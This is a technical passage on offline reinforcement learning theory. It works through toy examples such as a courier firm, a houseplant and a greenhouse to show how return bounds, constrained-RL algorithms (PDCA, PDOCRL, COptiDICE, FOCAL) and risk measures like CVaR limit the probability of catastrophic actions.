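For the courier firm, G and L are both 1 and the optimal policy has an average return of 0.999, so p is at most ε + 0.001. The extra 0.001 is the share of trips on which the optimal policy crashes.

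The extra term also includes return lost to ordinary bad luck, which makes the bound useless in many problems. If gloomy weather limits the best possible average return to 7 out of 10, and using the kettle on a plant gives a return of 1, then p ≤ (ε + 3)/9. This bound is never below a third, however many records there are.

In calmer environments, the cruder bound has a practical advantage because it can be computed without knowing anything about the optimal policy. PEVI's estimate V̂₁ is a lower bound on the learned policy's return whenever its penalties bound the estimation error, so V̂₁ can replace J(π*) − ε. On the ninth morning, PEVI's estimate for damp soil was 1.89 out of a possible 2. The return is 1 if the plant dies overnight, so the chance of a death that forfeits the tenth day's reward is at most 0.11, compared with a true chance of 0.01.

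### Why a larger penalty does not rescue the bound

Punishing disasters more heavily can raise Δ without lowering ε/Δ. Suppose a day with a dead plant earns −99 instead of 0. The kettle's action gap on the first morning rises from 9 to 900. The rewards also span a range a hundred times as wide, and since PEVI's penalties come from Hoeffding's inequality, they grow in proportion to that range. The bound on ε therefore grows by the same factor as Δ, and ε/Δ does not change. Adding 99 to every reward and dividing the result by 100 turns the new problem back into the old one.

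Punishment can help with a disaster that the reward has so far ignored, but only up to a point. The kettle on the tenth morning costs nothing under the original reward. If the designer subtracts B once when the plant is dead at the end, its action gap becomes B, and returns span 10 + B. Suppose the data are good enough to bound ε at 1 per cent of that span. Then

ε/Δ = 0.01 × (10 + B)/B.

The bound on the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent for B = 10, 1.1 per cent for B = 90 and 1.01 per cent for B = 990, and it never falls below 1 per cent. The guarantee on everyday reward gets worse as B grows. At B = 990 the bound on ε is 10, which is as much as a healthy plant earns in the whole episode.

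The same limit applies to a penalty based on variance. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* gives a recorded action a penalty that combines a standard deviation with a term proportional to the range of returns, which in that paper is the horizon. An action with no records gets a penalty of the order of the whole range. All of these scale with the rewards. So a heavier penalty for catastrophe can change which policy is optimal, as it would for the courier firm, but only more or better data can push ε/Δ below the level where it settles.

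### How many episodes one in a million takes

The theorems on return give the sample sizes needed for a target p. Take a process with H = 10, S = 100 states and C* = 2, and suppose each catastrophic action loses the full return of 10. This is the most favourable case, since only an action on the first step can lose that much. For p to be one in a million, ε must be 0.00001. The sample sizes in the table leave out constants and logarithms. In the table, gap_min is the smallest positive action gap in the process, and P is the smallest probability that the behaviour policy visits, at a given step, a state-action pair that the optimal policy uses.

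| Assumptions | Rate | Episodes that suffice | Episodes any algorithm needs in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| C* = 2 | H³SC*/ε² | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| C* = 2, gap_min = 1 | H⁴SC*/(ε gap_min) | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| P = 10⁻⁶, gap_min = 1 | H³/(P gap_min²) | 10⁹ | 10⁷ |

If a million growers each recorded ten-day episodes without a break, they would take about 55 million years, 5,500 years and 27 years to collect the three amounts of data that suffice.

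The top row is the minimax rate, under which each tenfold reduction in p takes a hundred times as much data.

The other two rows come from Wang, Cui and Du, who show that a version of VI-LCB needs fewer episodes when the optimal action is clearly better than the rest. The algorithm does not need gap_min or P as inputs.

Their proof for the middle row starts from what they call the deficit, the amount by which pessimism lowers the reward of an action. The usual analysis bounds the suboptimality by the sum of the deficits along the optimal policy's path. But a deficit too small to change which action ranks highest does no harm. Wang, Cui and Du prove that one can ignore the part of each deficit below gap_min/(2H), at the price of doubling what is left:

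gap ≤ 2 Σ E_π*[max(0, deficit − gap_min/(2H))].

For any threshold t, max(0, x − t) is at most x²/t. A deficit shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so its square shrinks as 1/n. The number of records needed therefore grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and reducing p tenfold takes only ten times as much data.

The bottom row has no ε. With N episodes, the data should contain, on average, at least NP records of each state-action pair on the optimal policy's path. Once the error at each step is below gap_min/H, the errors add up to less than gap_min over the episode. The pessimistic value of the optimal action is then higher than the true value of any worse action, which is at least that action's pessimistic value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm picks an optimal action in every state that the optimal policy visits, its policy never leaves those states, and its return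 is exactly optimal.

Coverage as measured by P is a much stronger requirement than a small C*. If the records come from the optimal policy, C* is 1, but P can be tiny because it depends on the rarest state. In the greenhouse, P is one in 10,000 and the smallest action gap is 0.5, so the formula gives 40,000 mornings. That is not far from the 63,000 mornings needed, by direct calculation, to avoid a tie in the leak state with 95 per cent probability.

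Wang, Cui and Du also give a bound of H³SC*/(ε gap_min) + H/P for data that satisfy both coverage conditions. In the example this is 2 × 10¹⁰ episodes, which is worse than the bottom row. The bound is useful when some states are extremely rare. When P is one in a billion, it gives 3 × 10¹⁰ episodes, while exact optimality would take 10¹².

The lower bounds use a process made up of HS separate bandit problems, each of which must be visited many times before any algorithm can identify its best action. With fewer than about H/(P gap_min²) episodes, every algorithm has an expected gap of at least H gap_min/36 on some process of this kind. In the example, this minimum is 0.28, while the target is 0.00001. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of H², so the number of episodes needed in the worst case could be up to a hundred times lower than the sufficient numbers in the two lower rows.

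These lower bounds concern return, and the mistakes behind them need not be catastrophic. An action that loses 10 is easier to recognise than one that loses 1. Replacing gap_min by Δ in the argument for the bottom row, with the simpler Hoeffding bound, shows that about H⁴/(PΔ²) episodes, or 10⁸ in the example, are enough to keep VI-LCB from taking any catastrophic action in a state the optimal policy visits. This covers any catastrophe on the first step. Later in the episode, a smaller mistake may already have led to a state the optimal policy never visits, where the argument fails.

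Assuming gap_min = 1 is also optimistic. In the houseplant example, the smallest positive action gap is 0.01, for watering damp soil on the ninth morning. Using 0.01 raises the middle row to 2 × 10¹³ episodes and the bottom row to 10¹³. Larger penalties for disasters raise these counts further, because they shrink the action gaps of harmless mistakes relative to the range of rewards.

*On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues, 2022) extends the faster rates to processes that are linear in d known features, and allows the data to come from a learner that changed its behaviour while collecting it. Its algorithm restricts PEVI to actions the behaviour policy might take and trains it repeatedly on growing portions of the data. With K episodes, the gap in return shrinks as 1/K, multiplied by d³H⁵, the cube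 of a coverage coefficient and 1/gap_min. The gap in return reaches exactly zero after finitely many episodes if the optimal actions are unique and their features in the states the optimal policy visits span their features in the states the behaviour policy visits.

For comparison, about three million failure-free episodes of a fixed policy are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails at most once in a million episodes. Even the most favourable row of the table requires over three hundred times as many. Some of the difference arises because the data are needed to find a policy as well as check it, but much of it comes from bounding p through the return rather than directly.

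### Treating the catastrophe as the loss

An alternative is to have the algorithm minimise the probability of catastrophe directly. The cost is 1 at the first catastrophe in an episode and 0 at every other step, and the state records whether a catastrophe has already happened. A policy's expected total cost is then exactly its p, so bounding p doesn't require dividing by Δ. The designer can define catastrophes as events as well as actions, so the cost can also cover disasters that a reward-maximising policy would accept.

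An ordinary theorem would still bound the excess p at a rate of 1/√N. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, prove a faster rate for an algorithm they call P-DISCO. For each candidate policy, P-DISCO collects the candidate distributions of future cost that fit the data nearly as well as the best one does. It notes the highest expected cost among them, and returns the policy for which this figure is lowest. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every comparator π̃ among the candidate policies,

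p(π̂) − p(π̃) ≤ 9H √(C p(π̃) β / N) + 30H²Cβ/N.

Here N is the number of records per step, C is the coverage coefficient of π̃, and β is the logarithm of H|Π||F|/δ, where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and distributions. If the comparator never causes a catastrophe, the square-root term is zero and the bound shrinks as 1/N. Researchers call this a small-loss or first-order bound.

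The speed comes from an inequality between two distributions f and g with means f̄ and ḡ:

|f̄ − ḡ| ≤ √((f̄ + ḡ) D(f, g)).

D is the triangular discrimination, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For a distribution fitted by maximum likelihood, it falls as 1/N. If the true chance of catastrophe ḡ is zero, the inequality becomes f̄ ≤ √(f̄ D), so f̄ ≤ D. The rule of three has the same form, since it bounds the risk of an event that has not occurred in n cases at about 3/n.

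In the greenhouse, the staff always made the right choice, so C is 1 and p(π̃) is 0. Suppose P-DISCO considers all four policies and sixteen hypotheses about which actions cause explosions. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 mornings of data, its bound on explosions is 2.1 per cent of mornings, not much better than PEVI's 3.2 per cent. With a million mornings of data, its bound falls to 0.02 per cent, while PEVI's falls only to 0.32 per cent.

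For the process in the table, a p of one in a million requires 2 × 10⁸ × β records per step, leaving out the constant 30. With 100 states, ten steps and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, so β is at least 693 and the requirement is at least 1.4 × 10¹¹ records per step. This is about as many as in the middle row of the table, but it doesn't depend on an assumption about the smallest action gap. The comparator must, however, be almost free of catastrophes and well represented in the records. If every covered policy fails once in a hundred episodes, the theorem's bound on the chance of catastrophe cannot fall below 1 per cent.

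The loss function used to fit the estimates also matters. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) constructs single-decision problems in which the best policy's expected cost is at most 1/n, where n is the number of records. With probability at least 10 per cent, an algorithm that minimises squared error chooses a policy whose expected cost is at least 1/(32√n) higher. With a million records, that excess is at least 31 times the best policy's cost. It arises because one noisy record from a rare context can outweigh all the others. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, avoids the problem. It also suits a catastrophe indicator, because the probability of a yes fully determines the indicator's distribution.

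P-DISCO minimises p instead of maximising reward, so it may well return a safe but useless policy if the records cover one. An example is a greenhouse controller that never causes an explosion because it never lights the burner. The user can leave useless policies out of the candidate set, but has to know in advance which ones they are. The usual solution is to keep reward as the objective and add a separate constraint on catastrophe.

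In one situation the fast rate is available for reward itself. Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024), in *More Benefits of Being Distributional*, prove a second-order bound for P-DISCO, in which the variance of the comparator's total cost replaces its mean:

gap ≤ a constant × (H √(Var(π̃) C β / N) + H^2.5 C β / N).

The second-order bound adds little for a catastrophe indicator, because the indicator's variance, p(1 − p), is almost equal to p when p is small. But the cost can also be the shortfall in return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the optimal policy earns exactly 7 out of 10 every time, its average shortfall is large, so the first-order bound shrinks slowly, but its variance is zero, so the second-order bound still shrinks as 1/N. Dividing by the scaled Δ, which is 1 in the example, gives a requirement of about 6 × 10⁸ × β records per step. So when the optimal policy's return hardly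 varies, a theorem on return can bound the probability of catastrophic actions at the 1/N rate without a minimum action gap.

Neither bound yet comes with a practical algorithm. Applying the distributional Bellman backup to any candidate distribution must produce another candidate, which is a stronger form of the completeness assumption for Q-functions. Searching through the distributions that fit the data is computationally hard even when there are few enough states to list in a table. The experiments in both P-DISCO papers test related algorithms that learn by trial and error on single decisions, so they don't show how P-DISCO performs on a fixed dataset.

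## Theorems on expected cost in offline constrained reinforcement learning

To avoid policies that are safe but useless, a constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and adds a second signal, the cost. Both lie between 0 and 1 at every step, and the task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b,

where J_R and J_C are the policy's expected total reward and cost, and b is a limit that the user sets. A theorem for this problem has to bound both the loss of return, compared with the best policy that respects the limit, and the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit.

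The courier firm's fast route earned 0.999 per trip, with a fatal crash on one trip in 1,000, and its slow route earned 0.99 with no crashes. If the firm limits crashes to one in 2,000 trips, the best policy takes the fast route half the time, earning 0.9945 per trip and crashing exactly as often as the limit allows. Always taking the slow route would prevent every crash and earn 0.0045 less per trip, but the constrained objective doesn't reward a crash rate below the limit.

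### A price for each crash

The standard method puts a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) + λ(b − J_C(π)).

For a fixed multiplier λ, the best policy maximizes reward minus λ times cost. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe in *COptiDICE* how λ rises while the current policy exceeds the cost limit and falls when it does not. Such methods are called primal-dual, after the primal variable (the policy) and the dual variable (λ).

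When the penalty for a crash is zero, the courier firm's algorithm chooses the fast route. That route's crash rate is twice the limit, so the algorithm raises the penalty. At a penalty of 9 the two routes are equally good, because 0.999 − 0.001 × 9 = 0.99. Above 9 the algorithm switches to the slow route, which has no crashes, and lowers the penalty. The policy keeps switching, and its average over many rounds approaches an even split between the two routes. The limit determines the right penalty, so the firm doesn't have to work it out.

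Adjusting the penalty on cost is harder with offline data because the algorithm must estimate whether each policy it considers exceeds the cost limit without running it. Lee and colleagues point out that errors in estimated cost also matter more than errors in estimated reward. If every reward estimate is 0.1 too high, the ranking of policies does not change, but if every cost estimate is 0.1 too low, a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.1 will appear to meet it.

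The algorithm's intermediate policies may also take actions that the records barely cover. Suppose the rising penalty on crashes pushes the algorithm towards a third route, through a tunnel that couriers have used only three times. Three uneventful trips aren't enough to determine whether the tunnel's crash rate is above or below one in 2,000, so the algorithm has no reliable basis for raising or lowering the penalty. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, note that this problem brings back the strong coverage requirements that pessimistic methods had removed for unconstrained problems.

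### The Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm

Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, accept the strong coverage requirement. In each round, their algorithm, PDCA, does the following:

1. It fits Q-functions for the current policy's reward and cost.
2. It estimates the policy's expected total cost with a separate evaluation method.
3. It sets λ to a maximum value B if this estimate exceeds b, and to 0 otherwise.
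4. It shifts the policy towards actions with a high reward minus λ times cost.

After K rounds it returns a mixture of all K policies.

The theorem uses discounted totals and assumes the records are independent draws. The learner knows the reward and cost of every state and action, but not the transition probabilities. The learner's class of candidate Q-functions must contain the true reward and cost Q-functions of every candidate policy, and a second class must contain the density ratio between the optimal policy and the data. Unlike earlier work on offline constrained learning, PDCA does not need the completeness assumption.

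The records must also cover every candidate policy. Hong and colleagues measure coverage by C₂, the largest root-mean-square density ratio of any candidate. If there is only one decision, one record in 10,000 involves pouring boiling water on the plant, and one candidate always does this, then C₂ is at least 100. The data requirement grows with C₂², so this one candidate multiplies it by 10,000. Before learning starts, a designer who wants to avoid collecting records of dangerous actions must therefore exclude the policies that take them.

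The last main assumption is Slater's condition: some candidate policy must respect the limit with room to spare. Its expected cost must be at most b − φ/(1 − γ) for a known φ > 0. This keeps the price from growing without bound. Let λ* be the price at the optimum. At that price, no policy does better than the optimal one, so the policy with room to spare gives

J_R(π*) ≥ λ*φ/(1 − γ).

The left-hand side is at most 1/(1 − γ), so λ* is at most 1/φ. For the courier firm, the slow route gives φ = 0.0005, so this bound is 2,000, although λ* is actually 9.

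Under these assumptions, and with enough rounds, PDCA's return is within a constant times ε of the best possible, and its cost is at most b plus a constant times ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of records it needs is proportional to

C₂² ln(size of the classes / δ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ φ² ε²).

The algorithm can avoid the excess cost by aiming for the stricter limit b − φε and raising the maximum Lagrange multiplier B to 5/φ. Its expected cost is then at most b, and it needs the same order of data. One of the paper's lemmas shows that if the algorithm solves the joint problem over policy and multiplier to within an error ξ, its cost exceeds its target by at most ξ/(B − λ*), where λ* is the optimal multiplier. With ξ = 2ε and λ* at most 2/φ, the excess is at most two thirds of φε, which is less than the margin of φε. The theorem also assumes that the class of density ratios contains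 the ratio of an optimal policy for some stricter limit.

Hong and colleagues call this exact satisfaction, but the limit still applies to an average over episodes, and the guarantee can fail with probability δ.

### Covering only the optimal policy

Ko and colleagues remove the need for the data to cover every candidate policy. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, estimates reward and cost by reweighting the records. If a policy visits a state and action three times as often as the data do, each record of that pair counts three times. The algorithm considers only weights up to C*, the largest density ratio between the optimal policy and the data. The user must supply an upper bound on C*. Capping the weights limits the influence of each record, so the estimates remain reliable even when the data do not cover some candidate policies.

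The weights may not match the policy. Ko and colleagues construct an example in which turning left at the start leads to a reward of 1 at every later step. Turning right leads to a fork, where left gives 2 at every later step and right gives nothing. With γ = ½, both first moves are worth 1 as long as the policy turns left at the fork. A policy that turns right twice earns nothing, yet it can still qualify as a solution, because the weights cover only the path that turns left at the start and so don't reflect the policy's mistake at the fork.

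To rule out such false solutions, PDOCRL's class of Q-functions must contain, for every candidate policy, the reward Q-function and certain combinations of the reward and cost Q-functions. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. The records, by contrast, need to cover only the optimal policy.

The paper expresses constraints as extra rewards that must stay above a threshold. With an extra reward of 1 minus the cost, the guarantee becomes

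J_C(π̂) ≤ b + ε/(1 − γ),

and the loss of return has the same bound, ε/(1 − γ). Here ε is proportional to

C*(1/φ + 1/(1 − γ)) √(ln(size of the classes / δ) / n)

for n records, so the amount of data grows as 1/ε², as it does for PDCA. PDOCRL is also easier to compute. It uses standard optimisation steps, whereas PDCA has to solve minimax problems that are intractable in general.

### A safe average of unsafe policies

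Like PSPI, both algorithms draw one policy from a mixture for each episode. The bound on cost applies only to the mixture, so individual policies can exceed the cost limit. In the courier example, half of the policies always take the fast route and crash at twice the permitted rate.

The theorems therefore give no guarantee to a user who keeps only the last policy. If a firm draws one policy from the mixture and installs it in every vehicle, the expected cost is still within the limit, but a bad draw affects the whole fleet. Hong and colleagues approximated the mixture in some of their neural network experiments by averaging the results of policies saved every 2,500 training steps.

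In principle, a single policy can match the mixture's expected cost by choosing actions in each state with the same frequencies as the mixture. This requires knowing how often the mixture visits each state-action pair, which the algorithm can't observe offline.

### From expected cost to the chance of catastrophe

If the cost is again 1 at the first catastrophe and 0 otherwise, its undiscounted expectation is p, and a guarantee of this kind becomes

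p ≤ b + ε.

The learner must know the cost of each state and action in advance, so the designer has to assign the cost to something recognisable. For root rot, this could be the first day the plant is dead. If the designer assigned the cost to watering instead, it would have to equal the probability of rot, which is unknown.

The bound is useful only if ε is no larger than b. If b is one in a million and ε is 0.01, the guarantee allows a catastrophe in one episode out of 100. A small b also forces φ to be small. Costs cannot be negative, so even a policy that never causes a catastrophe is only b below the limit, and φ is at most (1 − γ)b. Hong and colleagues call Slater's condition mild because the user can always loosen the limit slightly. But when the limit is one in a million, a loosening that is slight in absolute terms could multiply the permitted risk many times.

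The table shows roughly how many records the theorems require when γ = 0.9 and φ is as large as possible, leaving out constants, logarithms and the coverage factors. In the second and fourth columns, the excess cost is at most about b. In the third, the cost does not exceed the limit, and the loss of return is about 0.1 out of a possible 10.

| Limit b on the discounted cost | PDCA, aiming for b | PDCA, aiming for a stricter limit | PDOCRL |
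|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10¹⁴ | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| 1 in a million | 10³⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁸ |

Aiming for a stricter limit takes far less data because ε then measures only the loss of return and doesn't have to shrink with b. 10²⁰ records is still far too many to collect, but the table gives sufficient amounts, and the true requirement may be much smaller. The proofs allow for costs that vary over their whole range, whereas the indicator of a rare catastrophe has a tiny variance, which made the 1/N rates for such indicators possible.

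### Late catastrophes

Both theorems use discounted cost, which weakens the link to p. With γ = 0.99, a catastrophe at step 500 adds only about 0.7 per cent (0.99⁵⁰⁰) as much to the cost as one at the start. To ensure that p stays below 1 per cent over 500 steps, the limit on discounted cost would have to be about 1/15,000.

In a process that runs indefinitely, the discounted cost can stay low even when catastrophe is certain. Suppose a policy has a one-in-10,000 risk at every step. Its expected discounted cost is

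0.0001 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0099,

which meets a limit of 0.01. Yet the chance of a catastrophe within 50,000 steps is over 99 per cent.

When γ is 0.99, the discounted cost does equal a probability of catastrophe if the process has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each step, and so lasts 100 steps on average. A designer can therefore choose γ to match the expected length of deployment. However, PDCA's data requirement has (1 − γ)⁴φ² in its denominator, and φ is at most (1 − γ)b, so for a given b and ε, a deployment ten times as long can require a million times as many records.

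### Costs that add up

Many costs accumulate over an episode, such as the number of seconds a car spends above the speed limit. An average then says much less about rare disasters. For costs that are never negative, Markov's inequality gives

Pr(total cost ≥ x) ≤ J_C(π)/x.

A limit of 20 on the average cost per episode allows a policy that incurs a cost of 2,000 in 1 per cent of episodes and nothing in the rest. Markov's inequality limits the chance of a total of 2,000 or more to 1 per cent, which this policy reaches exactly. The inequality gives no information about totals of 20 or less. If a fatal crash adds 1 to the total, the same as one second of speeding, the limit allows a fatal crash in every episode.

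The designer can instead give catastrophes their own indicator cost and limit. Both theorems allow several constraints, and the amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints. But one policy must satisfy all of them with the same margin φ, so the strictest limit largely determines how much data is needed.

### An upper limit on estimated cost

COptiDICE, the algorithm of Lee and colleagues, is a more practical way to handle errors in estimated cost. It also reweights the records to estimate a policy's cost, then calculates how high that estimate could be if the data had been slightly different. To do this, it searches for the small shift in the weights that gives the highest cost, up to a set Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ). It then uses this upper estimate to adjust the multiplier.

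Suppose the courier firm has 1,000 records of the fast route, including one crash. The plain estimate of the crash rate is 0.001. If the allowed divergence is 0.0038, the upper estimate is about 0.0049. If the records contain no crashes, the upper estimate is zero however large the divergence, because reweighting the records can't add a crash that isn't in them. The rule of three would still give an upper bound of 0.003.

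The figure of 0.0038 comes from CoinDICE, an earlier method whose upper estimate provably reaches the chosen confidence level as the dataset grows. This proof does not apply to COptiDICE, because COptiDICE simplifies the calculation and lets the user set the divergence.

Lee and colleagues tested COptiDICE on 10,000 small, randomly generated problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the behaviour policy had a cost of 0.11, methods that stayed close to the data also tended to exceed the limit, including a version of COptiDICE without the upper estimate. The full version generally met the limit, but the reported costs are averages over the problems, so it may have exceeded the limit in some of them. The test is still good evidence that staying close to the data is not enough to meet the limit when the behaviour policy exceeds it.

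In large problems, COptiDICE has to turn its weights into a policy by imitating the records, giving some more weight than others. Ko and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which this step fails with probability at least 1/4, however many records there are. The weights imply an optimal policy with a return of 1/2, but imitation produces one with a return of 1/14. The resulting policy may therefore violate a cost limit even if the weights satisfy it.

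Other practical methods do not use a multiplier. In *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) first train a model to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with low expected future cost. They then look for high reward among the actions that are likely under this model.

### Constraints on every state

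A stricter approach forbids unsafe states altogether. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls a state feasible if some policy can avoid every violation from there on. A car travelling too fast to stop before a wall is already in an infeasible state, though it has not yet hit anything. In feasible states, the aim is to maximise return without ever causing a violation, and in infeasible ones, to keep violations as small as possible.

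Under this rule, a policy may no longer cause the rare disasters that an expected-cost limit permits. When the cost is an indicator of catastrophe, the rule amounts to setting the limit b to zero. Slater's condition then fails, because no policy can have a negative cost. One version of PDCA doesn't need the condition, but it guarantees only that the cost is close to the limit, and the amount of data it requires grows as 1/ε⁴. If every available action carries some risk, no state is strictly feasible, which leaves only the weaker aim of keeping violations small.

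Keswani and colleagues learn a hazard function from the records, which estimates the worst future violation after each action. A value of zero or below means that the action seems safe. During training, their method, FOCAL, moves the policy from recorded actions towards nearby ones with higher estimated reward. They prove that if the recorded action seems safe, the estimated hazard of the target action is at most

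½ × step size × steepness of the reward estimate × steepness of the hazard estimate.

This number is positive, so the target may already have the wrong sign. The bound also applies to the estimated hazard, which may be wrong, and not to the actions the policy takes once deployed.

After deployment, FOCAL generates several candidate actions, discards those with an estimated hazard above zero, and picks the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If the hazard function were exact and each candidate had some chance of being feasible, the probability of finding a feasible one would approach 1 as the number of candidates grew. With 16 candidates, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being feasible, the chance of finding none would be 18.5 per cent. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the filter reduces violations but does not eliminate them.

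Discounting can hide late violations here too. The method assigns −1 to a safe state and 25 to a violation, and discounts the hazard so that it can learn from single transitions. If a violation is certain to occur t steps later, the hazard value is

26γᵗ − 1.

With γ = 0.99, this falls below zero once the violation is more than 324 steps away, so the method would classify a state as feasible even though a violation is unavoidable. The experiments do not test the state-wise rule directly, because they count a policy as safe if its average cost per episode is within a limit.

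## Theorems on the tail of the return

Limiting expected cost requires someone to define a separate cost signal. Risk-sensitive methods keep the return instead, but give extra weight to the worst returns rather than judging a policy by its mean. The courier firm's two routes are a useful test case. The fast route returns 0 on the one trip in 1,000 that ends in a crash and 1 on every other trip, while the slow route always returns 0.99.

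### Scoring the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level τ is the average return over the worst fraction τ of episodes. On the fast route, the worst 5 per cent of trips consist of the 0.1 per cent that crash and 4.9 per cent that do not, so the CVaR at the 5 per cent level is 4.9/5 = 0.98. At the 0.1 per cent level, all the worst trips are crashes and the CVaR is 0. At τ = 1, CVaR is the mean return. The slow route has a CVaR of 0.99 at every level, so a firm that maximises CVaR prefers it when τ is below 10 per cent.

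Entropic risk has no cut-off between bad episodes and the rest. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, define it for a return X as

−(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)],

where a larger positive β means more caution. The exponential grows quickly as X falls, so low returns dominate the average. The fast route scores 0.998 with β = 1 and 0.69 with β = 10. The slow route becomes the better choice once β exceeds about 3.6.

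Both measures belong to a family called optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs):

OCE(X) = the largest value of b + E[u(X − b)] over all b.

One can think of b as an amount that the user banks in advance. The utility function u scores the rest of the return, and penalises a shortfall at least as heavily as it rewards a surplus. For CVaR, u subtracts 1/τ per unit of shortfall and adds nothing for a surplus. On the fast route, with b between 0 and 1, only a crash leaves a shortfall, so the expression is b − 0.001b/τ. At the 5 per cent level this is 0.98b, which is highest at b = 1 and gives 0.98 again. At the 0.1 per cent level it is 0 for every b in that range.

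An exponential u gives entropic risk, and a quadratic u gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024, *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*). With a multiple of 1, the quadratic u gives the fast route a score of 0.998. Like the mean, these scores leave out any harm that is not included in the return.

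### Two kinds of caution

Suppose a gardener has two packets of seeds. In the mixed packet, half the seeds are dead. In the mystery packet, the seeds are either all alive or all dead, with equal odds. A single seed from either packet has a 50 per cent chance of growing. Sowing one seed from the mystery packet would show whether the rest are alive, but testing would not make the mixed packet more reliable. Uncertainty that more data could remove is called epistemic, and chance in the environment itself is called aleatoric.

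A pessimistic penalty guards against epistemic uncertainty, while a risk measure usually guards against aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that a utility function can guard against either, depending on where one applies it. If the gardener applies a cautious utility to each seed's outcome, the packets score the same. But if the gardener first averages the outcomes under each hypothesis about a packet and then applies the utility, only the mystery packet loses value.

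The clinic's new drug, which may kill one patient in 1,000, shows why both kinds matter. PEVI, which compares averages, chose the lethal drug in 20 per cent of datasets. At the 5 per cent level, a single death among 3,000 patients lowers the new drug's estimated CVaR to 0.993, below the old drug's 0.9995. Because the penalties are equal, a pessimistic learner that used CVaR would then keep the old drug. It would choose the lethal drug only in the 5 per cent of datasets without a death, the lowest rate possible for an algorithm that always accepts a harmless drug.

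*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) describes two earlier algorithms, ORAAC and CODAC, that handle the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Both learn the distribution of returns and apply a risk measure to it. To deal with missing data, ORAAC keeps the policy close to the records, while CODAC lowers the values of unfamiliar actions. The paper's own algorithm, 1R2R, uses one risk measure for both purposes. It trains several models of the environment on the same records and simulates episodes with them, giving extra weight to bad next states. Where data are scarce, the models' predictions differ, which makes the simulated outcomes more variable and so lowers the score.

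If the models' predictions are Gaussian and the value is linear in the next state, the variance from chance and the variance from disagreement between the models add up. With standard deviations of 0.3 from chance and 0.4 from disagreement, the total standard deviation is 0.5, and the CVaR at the 10 per cent level is 0.88 below the mean. Unlimited data would reduce that difference to 0.53. But a Gaussian is a poor model of a rare disaster. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the fast route's return has a CVaR of 0.89 at the 0.1 per cent level, while the true CVaR is 0.

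Mixing the two kinds of uncertainty also makes it harder to tell whether more data would help. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) make this criticism of methods that take the lowest estimate from a group of Q-functions. They also point out that what the data cover depends on the attitude to risk of whoever generated them. If a cautious operator always replaces a machine early, even a very large dataset will contain little about how worn machines fail.

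### From CVaR to the chance of catastrophe

Suppose every catastrophic episode returns 0 and every other episode returns at most 1. If a policy's CVaR at level τ is at least v, and v is positive, then

p ≤ τ(1 − v).

If p were τ or more, the worst fraction τ of episodes would all be catastrophes and the CVaR would be 0. So p is less than τ, and the worst episodes include all the catastrophes plus a share τ − p of others. Their average return is at most (τ − p)/τ = 1 − p/τ, which must be at least v, so p ≤ τ(1 − v). For the fast route, a CVaR of 0.98 at the 5 per cent level gives p ≤ 0.001, and this bound is exact.

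With τ = 1, this bound is the cruder one from returns alone, which counts return lost to ordinary bad luck as if catastrophes had caused the loss. A lower τ reduces that problem. If gloomy weather lowers the return of every safe episode to 0.7 and catastrophes are negligibly rare, the upper bound on p is 30 per cent using the mean, but 1.5 per cent using the CVaR at the 5 per cent level.

The condition that catastrophic episodes return 0 is easy to violate. For example, an episode in which a houseplant dies on the ninth night still returns nine tenths of the maximum. If catastrophic episodes can return up to c, the bound becomes τ(1 − v)/(1 − c) and requires v > c.

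The theorems below bound the gap between the learned policy's score and the best policy's score, v*. For CVaR, this gives

p ≤ τ(1 − v* + gap),

provided the gap is smaller than v*. If every well-covered policy has a bad tail, the learned policy can have one too.

### Bounding the whole distribution of rewards

Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, study single decisions in varying contexts. Their learner is given the behaviour policy's probability of taking each action in each context, and chooses from a class of policies of limited complexity. For every policy π in the class, it reweights the records, as high-confidence policy improvement does, to estimate F(t), the probability that the reward under π is at most t. If the behaviour policy never takes π's action in some context, the learner can assume the lowest possible reward there.

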